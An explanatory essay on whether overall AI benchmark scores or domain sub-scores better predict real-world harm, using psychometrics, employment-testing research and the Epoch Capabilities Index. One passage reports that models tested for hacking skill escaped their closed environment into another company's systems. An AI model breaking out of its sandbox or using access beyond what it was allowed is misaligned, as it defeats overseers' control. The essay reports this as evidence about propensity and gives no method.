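# Do Overall Capability Scores or Domain Scores Better Predict Risk from AI Systems?

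## Composite scores, sub-scores and what it means to predict harm

Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure what an AI model can do. They run a prominent model through dozens of these, in mathematics, programming, biology, computer security and other fields, and publish an overall score for the model and a separate score for each field. Companies consider these scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and regulators when deciding which models to supervise. A model with an ordinary overall score can still be unusually good in one field, such as breaking into computers.

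It is an open question whether overall scores or domain scores better predict what happens after a model is released, especially whether anyone is harmed. One view favours the overall score because averaging many tests cancels out the quirks of each. Another favours domain scores because a particular harm requires particular skills. For example, someone attacking a hospital's network gains little from a model's skill at geometry. A more sceptical view is that neither score predicts much, since harm also depends on how the model tends to behave, the safeguards around it and who can access it.

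### How testers build the scores

To run a benchmark, a tester puts hundreds or thousands of questions to a model, marks each answer and reports the share that were correct. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes how leaderboards, which are public rankings of models, compress these results twice. They reduce all the answers on one benchmark to one score, then reduce the benchmark scores to one number for the model. A composite score is any single number that, like this one, combines a model's results on many benchmarks. The simplest composite is an average. A more elaborate one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. A sub-score covers one domain or skill, such as cyber or mathematics, and uses only part of the benchmark suite.

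Both compressions rest on assumptions that few leaderboards check. The questions in a benchmark should all measure the same thing, and benchmark totals should be comparable indicators of a smaller set of abilities. Once a model's ability is accounted for, its answer to one question should not help predict its answer to another. Where these assumptions fail, Hardy and colleagues argue, the same total may mix general ability, skill at one particular benchmark, near-duplicate questions and quirks of the test procedure in unknown proportions. They analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that answers were correlated in ways that none of the abilities they modelled could explain. Information about who had submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

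### From a score to a harm

Three steps lie between a benchmark score and a harm, and a study that confirms one of them leaves the others open.

The score first has to reflect an ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about any particular mathematics benchmark. A benchmark score misrepresents that ability when test questions have leaked into the training data, the answer key contains errors, or the model fails on a paraphrase of a question it got right. Researchers test whether scores reflect an ability by comparing benchmarks with one another, and much of the statistical work on AI scores covers only this step.

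Someone then has to use the ability, which requires access to the model, a way past its safeguards, and enough knowledge to ask for the right thing and act on the reply. Evidence about this step comes from experiments in which one group of people does a task with the model and another does it without. How much better the first group does is called the uplift. Testers' attempts to get around a model's safeguards also provide evidence about this step.

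When a model takes the harmful action itself, its propensity matters, meaning how likely it is to do something harmful that it is able to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington policy institute, distinguishes propensity from ability, since a model can be obedient and still help a criminal, or disobedient and harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking skill had shown both ability and disobedience by getting out of their closed environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A hacking score measures whether a model could do this, but to learn whether it would, testers have to watch what it does when nobody has asked for an attack.

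Finally, use has to lead to harm. CSIS describes a ladder whose rungs are money, materials, expertise, equipment and access, leading to a gate where a given harm becomes feasible for a given person or group. AI can supply some of the rungs. It can explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge, and it can write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the author. The same model therefore poses a different level of risk when a novice uses it than when a state laboratory does. Records of real incidents are the direct evidence on this step. Laboratory trials with volunteers provide partial evidence, since they show whether people who have a model's advice can also carry out the physical work.

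In testing, a criterion is the outcome outside the test that a score is meant to predict, such as job performance for an employment test or a successful attack for a cyber benchmark. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes criterion validity as a correlation between the score and such an outcome, and its predictive form as how well the score predicts a system's performance in real use. AI research rarely has a criterion of this sort. Severe harms are too rare to compare with scores across hundreds of cases, so researchers mostly use another benchmark in place of the outcome, and a successful result shows only that one test predicts another.

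### Summarising old results and predicting new ones

Much of the support for composite scores rests on variance explained, a statistic that measures how much of the variation in a given dataset a factor or score accounts for.

Take four benchmarks and suppose that every pair correlates at 0.7 across a group of models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Rescale each benchmark so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance 4. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the four that captures as much of this total as possible. Since all the correlations are equal, the weights are equal too, and the variance along this first component is each benchmark's own 1 plus 0.7 for each of its three partners:

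1 + (3 × 0.7) = 3.1

Dividing by 4 gives 77.5%, the share of the variance among the models that the component explains with a single number. The other 22.5% of each benchmark's variance is left unexplained. If one of the four benchmarks is a hacking test, its unexplained variance may be the part a safety team wants to know about.

A first component this large usually indicates a general factor, the statistical dimension that accounts for the tendency of all test scores to rise and fall together. The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, warns that a single underlying ability is only one theory of why the scores move together, and that several rival theories produce the same pattern without one.

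Published figures for AI models vary a good deal. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer gets 90% from 19 models and 5 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the ECI, the first component accounts for only about half. The figures differ partly because each describes a particular set of models and tests, and partly because the methods differ. Some analysts count only the variance that benchmarks share. In the invented case, a single common factor would account for 100% of that shared variance but 70% of the total.

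Held-out prediction is a harder test. The analyst hides some results, builds the predictor from the rest and checks it against the hidden results. Suppose the analyst hides the fourth benchmark in the example and predicts it from the average of the other three. That average correlates with the hidden scores at 0.78, so it accounts for 61% of their variance. This is lower than the first component's 77.5% because that component included the fourth benchmark's own scores. The typical error is about 0.62 standard deviations, compared with one standard deviation for a guess made without any information about the models. With real data the result can be worse, because the analyst has to estimate the correlations from a limited sample and new models may not follow them.

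Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, found that whole disciplines confuse explanation with prediction and assume that a model that explains well will also predict well. By explanation she means testing a causal theory, whereas a component that condenses a table of scores is closer to what she calls descriptive modelling. Her point still applies, because even a good summary of existing observations is not a prediction of new ones.

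Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction gained by adding one score to another. In the example, one benchmark alone accounts for 49% of the variance in the hidden one, and adding two more raises this to 61%, an incremental validity of 12 percentage points. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) takes the idea from the psychologist Lee Sechrest's 1963 work and adapts it to leaderboards, where no outside criterion exists. For harm, the test would be whether adding a cyber sub-score to the composite improves forecasts of real attacks. A cyber sub-score could correlate strongly with attacks and still fail this test if it did so only because it rises with the other scores.

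### The case for the composite

A sub-score rests on fewer questions than a composite does, so luck affects it more. As a result, the total can predict a person's skill in one area better than the score for that area does. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education*, found this in an exam on test theory taken by 319 psychology students. They divided its 34 questions into 20 on concepts and 14 on facts and estimated each student's true standing on each part, meaning the score the student would average over many equivalent exams. The observed sub-scores removed 58% of the squared error for concepts and 52% for facts, while the total score removed 80% for both. The two skills were correlated strongly enough that answers about facts also helped estimate a student's grasp of concepts. A statistics exam with 350 students gave the same result.

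Shmueli's treatment of prediction error puts the argument in general form:

expected squared error = unavoidable noise + bias² + estimation variance

A composite score treats a model as equally good at everything. This is false, so the composite has some bias, which is the error that comes from using too simple a description. A profile of sub-scores has less bias but more estimation variance, which is the error that comes from fitting to a limited sample. The composite can therefore still predict harm better, and it often should when there are few models and the tests are noisy.

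It is less clear how far the exam result applies to AI. Meijer and colleagues cite a review which concluded that sub-scores based on fewer than 10 questions almost never add anything, and that useful ones need about 20 questions and must measure something distinct. AI benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so they are easily long enough. But averaging benchmarks does not reduce all their errors. Kearns appeals to the law of large numbers, by which combining many measurements improves an estimate even if each is flawed, but this works only to the extent that the flaws are independent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found many that are not. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined, for a subset of them, what makes two benchmarks rank models similarly. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, had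 about twice the effect of a shared subject. Averaging ten benchmarks with the same format therefore does not reduce the format's influence.

### The case for sub-scores

A second invented case shows why it is useful to look at single domains. Model A scores 150 in each of five domains. Model B scores 145 in four of them and 170 in cyber.

| | Cyber | Each of the other four domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
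| Model A | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Model B | 170 | 145 | 150 |

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or law requires added safeguards or restricts release. Suppose the developer has set one for cyber at 160, and only B exceeds it. Anyone who sees only the averages can't tell the two models apart, and no refinement of the average will help, because combining the five scores into one number removes the information that distinguishes them.

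Noise complicates even this case. If half the variation in sub-scores around a model's average is due to chance, the best estimate of B's cyber ability is halfway between 170 and 150, at 160, which is the threshold. The developer can still use the sub-score to distinguish B from A, but it is no longer enough to decide what to do about B.

Real models are stronger in some domains than others. Besides the general component, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller one that contrasts skill at multi-step computer tasks with skill at vision and mathematics. Models from Anthropic's Claude family were at one end and several OpenAI models were at the other. This component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI thinks it fits what Anthropic has been trying to build. CSIS also expects danger to be uneven across domains, because developers train heavily on skills that are easy to check automatically,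 such as coding, and because an entire cyber operation can take place online.

Hardy and colleagues compared several possible structures for leaderboard data by how well each predicted answers not used to fit it. One general factor alone scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a specific factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. The general factor therefore accounts for most of the improvement over guessing, and the specific factors add some more.

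Desai and colleagues, by contrast, found that the usual labels hardly separate anything. They used held-out responses to test whether two benchmarks are better described by one underlying trait or by a trait each. Giving knowledge and reasoning separate traits improved prediction by 0.011 on the same measure, less than the 0.016 gained by giving two reasoning benchmarks separate traits. On that evidence, "knowledge" and "reasoning" scores rank models in much the same order. The study has limits that matter for risk, however. Its capability benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarising, all with single questions and single replies, and none tested whether a model could move through a network over many steps. The researchers also note that they did not remove the general dimension before comparing domains.

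The disagreement is partly about why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and models improve across the board only because customers want many things and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark results look similar in both worlds, but the risks differ because in the contingent world a developer can push hacking skill far ahead of other abilities, and a composite score will reflect only a fraction of the change.

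### The case against relying on either

Composite scores and sub-scores both measure only ability. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability "a poor proxy for human impact" because models with similar capability scores can behave differently and affect their users differently. It adds that several widely reported cases of harm developed over many conversations, and that a test that grades one reply at a time would miss them. On deliberate misuse, CSIS similarly argues that what matters is how much closer the model brings a particular person to causing a particular harm, compared with the tools that person already has.

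Safeguards and access limits can even reverse the expected relationship between capability scores and harm. If a developer gives its strongest hacking model only to a few vetted customers and sells a weaker one to everybody, the weaker model may be used in more real attacks. An analyst comparing scores with incidents would then find that higher scores went with less harm, even though the scores measured ability correctly and the developer restricted the stronger model because of them.

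Ability scores are still useful despite this argument, because low ability limits some harms. A model that cannot find a flaw in a piece of software will not exploit one, whatever its propensity and whoever is using it. But these limits need careful measurement. As CSIS notes, performance varies with the prompts, tools, time and expertise that testers bring, and a low score may only mean that they did not try as hard as an attacker would. When a score is high, ability no longer limits the harm, and the risk depends on propensity, safeguards and access.

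### Models released years apart

Pooling models from different years makes composite scores look more useful than they are. In a hypothetical collection with equal numbers of models from two years, the older models average 30 points in both mathematics and cyber, and the newer ones average 80 in both. Within each year, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the two skills are unrelated. Across the whole collection, the two scores still correlate at 0.86, because almost every newer model beats almost every older one at both. But an analyst comparing two models from the same year can't use their mathematics scores to predict which is better at cyber.

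Real collections have this problem in a milder form. Krakauer observes that people who sit an intelligence test are a sample from a population, whereas AI models form a sequence in which developers build each one to beat the last. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, which inflates the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. It cautions that models far apart in time will rank alike on almost any benchmark, and that one of its tests spans models from 2019 to 2025, so the small gap may be weaker support for a single scale than it looks. Zhu studied a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 and found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Size can have the same effect, as Kearns found that the dominant factor in his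 data was largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 and found that their results held in both halves, which is some evidence that the weak separation between domains is not simply a product of comparing old models with new. But each half still covered many months, and the open models in the full set ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

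Zhu advises buyers choosing between current models to compare those released within one window, which holds the trend fixed. The same reasoning applies to a safety team weighing two models released in the same month. Both models share most of the gains that put them above last year's models, and they differ largely in ways that a general factor leaves out. However, a single window contains few models. When Krakauer divided his models by period, the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% in the period that began in September 2024. This drop suggests that newer models may be specialising, but the later figure is based on only four models.

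## Employment tests: general ability against specific abilities

Employment researchers have been comparing overall scores with scores for separate skills for about a century. Unlike most people who study AI benchmarks, they can check scores against actual performance, because employers keep records of how well people work and supervisors can rate them. During the First World War, the US Army gave more than 1.7 million men a test that produced a single score (Kell and Lang, 2017, *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*). Separate scores for verbal, numerical, spatial and other skills later became more popular, and the armed forces built test batteries to measure those skills. From the 1980s onwards, a series of studies revived interest in the general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

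### The case that general ability is enough

The slogan of that revival, "not much more than g", comes from the titles of a series of papers by Malcolm Ree and colleagues. Ree and James Earles used it in 1991 for a study of success in training, and in 1994 they and Mark Teachout used it for a study of performance in military jobs. Both studies used the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of tests that the US military gives to recruits. The researchers used the first principal component of the battery to represent general ability and the remaining components to represent specific abilities (Nye, Ma and Wee, 2022, *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*). The first component predicted success in training and on the job, and the others added little.

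This design favors general ability. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so whatever the tests have in common is assigned to the first component, and only the remainder is left for the specific abilities. Nye and colleagues add that the first component also absorbs some of the variance unique to individual tests, which shrinks the remainder further.

Schmidt and Hunter summarized 85 years of research on hiring in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998). They concluded that general mental ability is the most valid predictor of future performance for people with no experience of the job. They estimated its correlation with job performance at 0.51, so general ability would account for about 26% of the variation in workers' performance.

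### How 0.51 became 0.31

The raw correlation behind that estimate, which covered jobs of medium complexity, was only 0.28. It came from the US Employment Service's studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery in hundreds of workplaces. In 1983, John Hunter applied two corrections to that figure.

The first correction allows for error in the criterion. Supervisors' ratings are partly a matter of luck, and this weakens any correlation with them. Hunter took the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance that is not random error, to be 0.60, and divided by its square root:

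0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

The second correction allows for range restriction. If an employer hires only applicants with high scores, the employees' scores are similar, and a correlation among them understates how well the test would sort all applicants. Hunter assumed that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees, which raised the estimate by another 42%, to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the first correction and reject the second. Most of the studies tested current workers whose employers had not used the test to hire them. These workers' scores would vary much less than applicants' scores only if the employers had hired by another method that correlated strongly with the test. A ratio of 1.5 between the two spreads would require a correlation of at least 0.80, and the highest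 correlations they could find between selection methods were about 0.50. They dropped the second correction, included jobs of every complexity, and pooled the American studies with two European reviews. Their estimate was 0.31, or about 10% of the variance in job performance.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the decision to leave studies of current employees uncorrected. The choice of correction matters a good deal. When Sackett and colleagues applied a formula for indirect range restriction as a check, their estimate rose only to 0.34, or to 0.36 if they also assumed less reliable ratings. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), combined newer data from 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a lower correlation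 of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

The revision also reversed the order of general ability tests and job knowledge tests. General ability tests were slightly ahead in the 1998 summary, at 0.51 against 0.48, but behind in the 2021 revision, at 0.31 against 0.40. These averages come from different sets of studies, so they don't compare the two kinds of test directly, and job knowledge tests are only useful for applicants who have already learned the job. Still, the evidence no longer shows that general ability tests predict performance better than job knowledge tests.

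### What narrow abilities add

Nye and colleagues suspected that the choice of tests explained why earlier studies had found little value in narrow abilities. A second predictor cannot add much if it nearly duplicates the first, and the military battery consisted mostly of tests closely related to general ability. The military has since removed two sub-tests that were less closely related to it, so later studies using the battery had even less chance of finding that a narrow ability mattered.

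The researchers gathered 896 correlations between ability and work outcomes from 201 samples collected since 1990. They found usable data on six narrow abilities: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), general knowledge, visual processing, processing speed, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. They then compared how much variance in those outcomes general ability explained on its own and with all six added.

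| Outcome | General ability alone | With six narrow abilities added |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the tasks of the job | 4% | 20% |
| Performance in training | 12% | 45% |
| Helpful behaviour beyond formal duties | 1% | 10% |

On these figures, narrow abilities matter far more than general ability, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Nye and colleagues took the correlations among abilities largely from one body of studies and the correlations with performance from another, so no single group of people supplied the whole pattern. Second, the regression weight on general ability for job tasks fell from 0.19 on its own to −0.77 once the narrow abilities were included. Read literally, this means that among people with equal narrow abilities, those with more general ability do their jobs worse. The researchers attribute the reversal at least partly to the strong correlations among the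 predictors. When they repeated the analysis with a method that limits extreme weights, the weight on general ability was about zero.

The narrow abilities added less in another of the researchers' analyses. In the table, general ability comes from separate tests, but here the researchers defined it as whatever the six narrow abilities share. That factor alone had a weight of 0.57 for performance in training, which corresponds to about 32% of the variance. Adding the narrow abilities raised the total to 37%, a gain of about 5 percentage points, compared with 33 in the table. A general score built from a broad set of tests captures most of what those tests can predict, at least for an outcome as broad as success in training.

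Across the analyses that allowed for overlap, general knowledge and processing speed made some of the largest contributions, and both are only moderately related to general ability. However, when Nye and colleagues took five of the abilities together, they found that a narrow ability did not predict performance significantly better in jobs that ranked it among their main requirements. This counts against the intuition that a particular outcome calls for a particular skill. They suggest that their outcomes were too broad to reveal such a match. For an accountant, for example, "performing the tasks of the job" includes work that needs no arithmetic.

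Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, makes the same point about outcomes in general. Overall job performance combines many things, so a general score, which is also a mixture, suits it well. Specific measures have a better chance of predicting well when the outcome is specific and researchers choose the measure to fit it. By this reasoning, a cyber sub-score should predict break-ins to computer networks better than it predicts AI harm overall.

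### Why the order of predictors matters

Suppose a general test and a verbal test each correlate at 0.5 with job performance and at 0.8 with each other. Either test alone accounts for 25% of the variance in performance. For the two together, the standard formula gives

(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.10 / 0.36 = 0.28

or 28%. An analyst who enters the general test first credits it with 25 percentage points and the verbal test with the remaining 3. One who enters the verbal test first gets the opposite result from the same data. Most of what the tests predict is common to both, and the first to enter takes all of the common part.

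Studies in the tradition of Ree and colleagues enter general ability first. Kell and Lang point out that this choice rests on the theory that general ability causes the overlap. An alternative, relative-importance analysis, divides the common part among the predictors. In the example, it would give each test 14 percentage points because the two are interchangeable.

Kell and Lang show the difference on real data from a 2010 review of studies that had used a seven-part German intelligence test. When general ability was entered into the regression first, it explained 19% of the variance in job performance, and the seven narrow abilities added 4.4 percentage points. Relative-importance analysis divided the same 23.4 points differently, giving 4.5 to verbal ability, 4.2 to general ability, 3.8 to number and 3.6 to reasoning. Employers had often used this test for administrative jobs, where verbal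 skill probably matters a lot.

This does not prove that verbal ability matters more than general ability, because a verbal score partly measures general ability, as Murphy notes of every specific test. A believer in *g* would therefore attribute some of the verbal share of the variance to general ability. Kell and Lang consider both analyses legitimate. They recommend entering general ability first when an employer already tests for it and wants to know what another test would add, and dividing the overlap when the analyst has no reason to prioritize either ability.

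### Explaining performance and predicting it

The order in which the tests enter the equation does not affect the forecast. Once both are in, their weights are the same whichever came first, so the employer ranks the applicants the same way. The order matters when explaining why some people do better than others.

Shmueli's distinction between explaining and predicting helps separate these two uses. An analyst who wants to explain performance keeps a variable in the model because, according to a theory, it is a cause. An analyst who wants to predict performance keeps any variable that improves forecasts for new people and is available when the forecast is made.

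Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall applied this distinction to psychology in 2017. They argued that the field's focus on explanation had produced elaborate theories that predicted future behaviour poorly, and they urged psychologists to test their predictions on held-out data, as machine learning researchers do.

The employment studies only partly meet that standard. A correlation between one ready-made test and job performance requires no fitting, so an employer can hope for a similar correlation among new staff. However, Nye and colleagues found that correlations were about 0.11 lower when time passed between the test and the measurement of performance. Their combination of general ability with six narrow abilities needs seven weights, which they estimated from the same correlations they used to judge the result. They adjusted the percentages for the number of predictors but did not test the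 weights on separate data.

Murphy's advice also depends on the purpose. He thinks general ability is hard to beat as a single, simple predictor of performance in almost any job. But he calls it a poor tool for understanding performance, because psychologists don't agree on what general ability is.

### When a sub-score is worth reporting

Test publishers face the more basic question of whether a sub-score measures its own skill well enough to print. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, consider a sub-score worthless if it is too unreliable to believe or if the total score already contains its information. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, had already combined these two concerns into a single comparison.

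The publisher can estimate a test-taker's true standing on the skill from the observed sub-score or from the observed total. The observed sub-score accounts for a share of the variance in true standing equal to its own reliability. The total is usually more reliable, but it measures something slightly different, so its reliability has to be reduced by the square of the true correlation. This is the correlation that the sub-score and the total would have if neither contained random error. The sub-score is worth reporting if

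sub-score reliability > (true correlation)² × total reliability

Suppose a cyber sub-score has a reliability of 0.75, a composite has a reliability of 0.95, and their true scores correlate at 0.92. The composite's squared correlation with true cyber skill is then 0.92² × 0.95 = 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the cyber score. The composite therefore gives the better estimate of cyber skill, just as exam totals gave better estimates for the psychology students whom Meijer and colleagues studied. If the true correlation is 0.80, the composite's figure falls to 0.61 and the cyber score is the better estimate. The two are equally accurate at a true correlation of about 0.89.

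A tester can also change the outcome by adding questions. Doubling the length of the cyber test with questions of the same quality would raise its reliability from 0.75 to 0.86. Even at a true correlation of 0.92, the sub-score would then beat a composite with no random error, since 0.86 is higher than 0.92², which is 0.85. The publisher can also combine the sub-score with the total, an option Haberman considers.

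A sub-score can pass Haberman's test by measuring a distinct skill precisely, even if that skill has no bearing on how anyone performs at work. *Criterion‐Related Validity*, an article in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, describes a method for testing whether a set of sub-scores accounts for more of the variance in an outside criterion than the total score does, and illustrates it with data from the SAT, the American college admissions test. For AI risk, a cyber sub-score would ideally pass both tests, and the second requires records of harm.

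### From employees to AI models

The arithmetic of correlated predictors is the same for AI models as for people. A regulator who can look up a composite score for free should enter it into the prediction first, then ask how much an expensive hacking test would add. If a laboratory has to run the hacking test anyway, it should start with that result and ask how much the composite score adds.

Range restriction also affects AI capability scores. If developers withhold the models with the highest hacking scores, records of real attacks will cover only the weaker ones, and the correlation between scores and attacks will probably look smaller than it would if every model were released. Correcting for this would require the scores of the unreleased models. Similar information was missing in the dispute over the 0.51 and 0.31 estimates, where researchers often did not know how much the applicants'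 scores had varied.

Sample size is a harder problem. With 1,000 employees, an observed correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.36. With 20 AI models, the interval is about −0.15 to 0.66, which includes both zero and correlations stronger than Schmidt and Hunter claimed. Twenty models are also too few to estimate separate weights for half a dozen domains without strong assumptions.

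Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent. Two employees from the same town have separate minds and mostly separate educations, but models from one developer may share training data and methods, and one may be a modified copy of another. Testing 20 models can therefore provide only as much information as testing far fewer independent ones. Shared training may also partly explain why researchers find a general factor in AI results.

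Developers can also train a model for the tests far more intensively than a job applicant can practise for an aptitude test, by generating thousands of similar problems and adjusting the model until it solves them. If this raises the score more than the underlying skill, predictions based on last year's models will overstate what new ones can do. Domain scores may be affected more than an overall score, because a developer can target one domain, while an overall score spreads the effect over many benchmarks.

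The outcome being predicted also differs. In the data that Nye and colleagues collected, the closest outcome to harm is counterproductive behaviour, meaning deliberate acts against the employer's interests. General ability correlated at 0.37 with objective measures of task performance but at only −0.21 with objective measures of counterproductive behaviour. When the measures were other people's ratings, the correlations were 0.23 and −0.07. More able employees therefore misbehaved slightly less. There is no reason to expect that more capable AI systems will also do less harm, because more ability makes some harmful acts possible. But the employment data do show that a test can predict good work much better than bad conduct.

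Misconduct at work is also common enough to count, and an employer who follows 1,000 people for a year can collect 1,000 performance ratings. If one AI model in fifty contributes to a catastrophic attack, however, a study of fifty models has only one such event for comparing how well overall and domain scores predict these attacks.

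## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale for many benchmarks

AI models rarely all take the same tests, unlike recruits who take the US military's test battery. Developers report different benchmarks for different releases, and most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right. A plain average would therefore compare a 2023 model's scores on easy tests with a 2026 model's scores on hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to avoid this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method.

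### How Epoch AI computes the index

The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-taker ability and test difficulty on one scale. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams, and it depends on overlap between the exams. For example, in Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a benchmark of competition math problems. From many such pairs of results, Epoch AI can estimate how much harder the second benchmark is, and then compare a model tested only on the harder benchmark with one tested only on the easier one.

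The core of the index is a logistic formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the prediction for ARC-AGI is

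0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966

1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) = 0.72

or 72%. The same model should score 59% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and 39%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark is therefore good at separating models of similar capability, but only near its own level of difficulty.

Epoch AI starts with only the scores, so it estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at the same time by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. To see what happens when benchmarks disagree, suppose we already know the difficulties and slopes above, and a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but 50% on WeirdML. The first score implies an ECI of about 150 and the second an ECI of 145.4. The ECI with the smallest total squared error is about 149, because a small change in capability alters the predicted ARC-AGI score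 much more than the predicted WeirdML score. Steep benchmarks near a model's level therefore affect its ECI more than shallow ones.

The original index minimised squared error in this way. Epoch AI has since replaced it with a Bayesian version, which Emilia Álvarez and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry described in November 2026. This version gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, on the assumption that scores vary less as they approach 0% or 100%:

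standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(predicted score × (1 − predicted score))

If a benchmark's noise is 0.10, scores vary by about 10 percentage points around a prediction of 50%, but by only 6 around a prediction of 90%. Neither version uses a model's release date, developer or training compute.

The formula does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change the differences between them, so every prediction would stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. In Ho and colleagues' original units, these models were at 1.81 and 2.65, so a difference of 0.84 becomes 20 points. GPT-4 goes from 1.60 to 125.

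Only differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The estimates also have margins of error. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and the smaller o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Epoch AI also found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so o1-mini's 5-point interval covers about four months of progress. A regulator with a capability threshold at 146 could not be confident that o3 had crossed it.

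### Saturated benchmarks and missing results

The best argument for the index is that it can rank models when individual benchmarks cannot. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though the second was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither benchmark can rank both pairs of models, but an index can do so by linking the two benchmarks through others of intermediate difficulty.

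The index also works when some benchmark results are missing. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible results, or about 19%. The method estimates each model's capability from the available results, without filling in the missing ones. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and in the current version at least four must be between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative about capability.

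Missing results can still bias the index when the gaps are not random, since a developer may publish its good scores and leave out the bad ones. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. These steps do not help when a developer has trained its model to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, those models are further behind closed models than the index suggests.

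A composite made from average scores also depends on how people divide up the tests. Standard item response theory uses the answer to each question, but many AI benchmarks publish only a total score. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Their collection probably also contains too much mathematics and reasoning. A company can choose a different mix. Anthropic's internal version mostly uses the company's own benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

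### How much one number predicts

Epoch AI found that the ECI had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it examined, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Part of this agreement arises because those benchmarks are inputs to the index. The models in Ho and colleagues' data had about seven scores each, so a simple average of seven benchmarks gives a sense of the effect's size. If the seven were unrelated, each would still correlate at 0.38 with the average, because it makes up a seventh of it. If they correlated with one another at 0.7, each would correlate at 0.86 with the average of all seven and at 0.81 with the average of the other six. The ECI is not a simple average, but including a benchmark in it can inflate the correlation between them in the same way.

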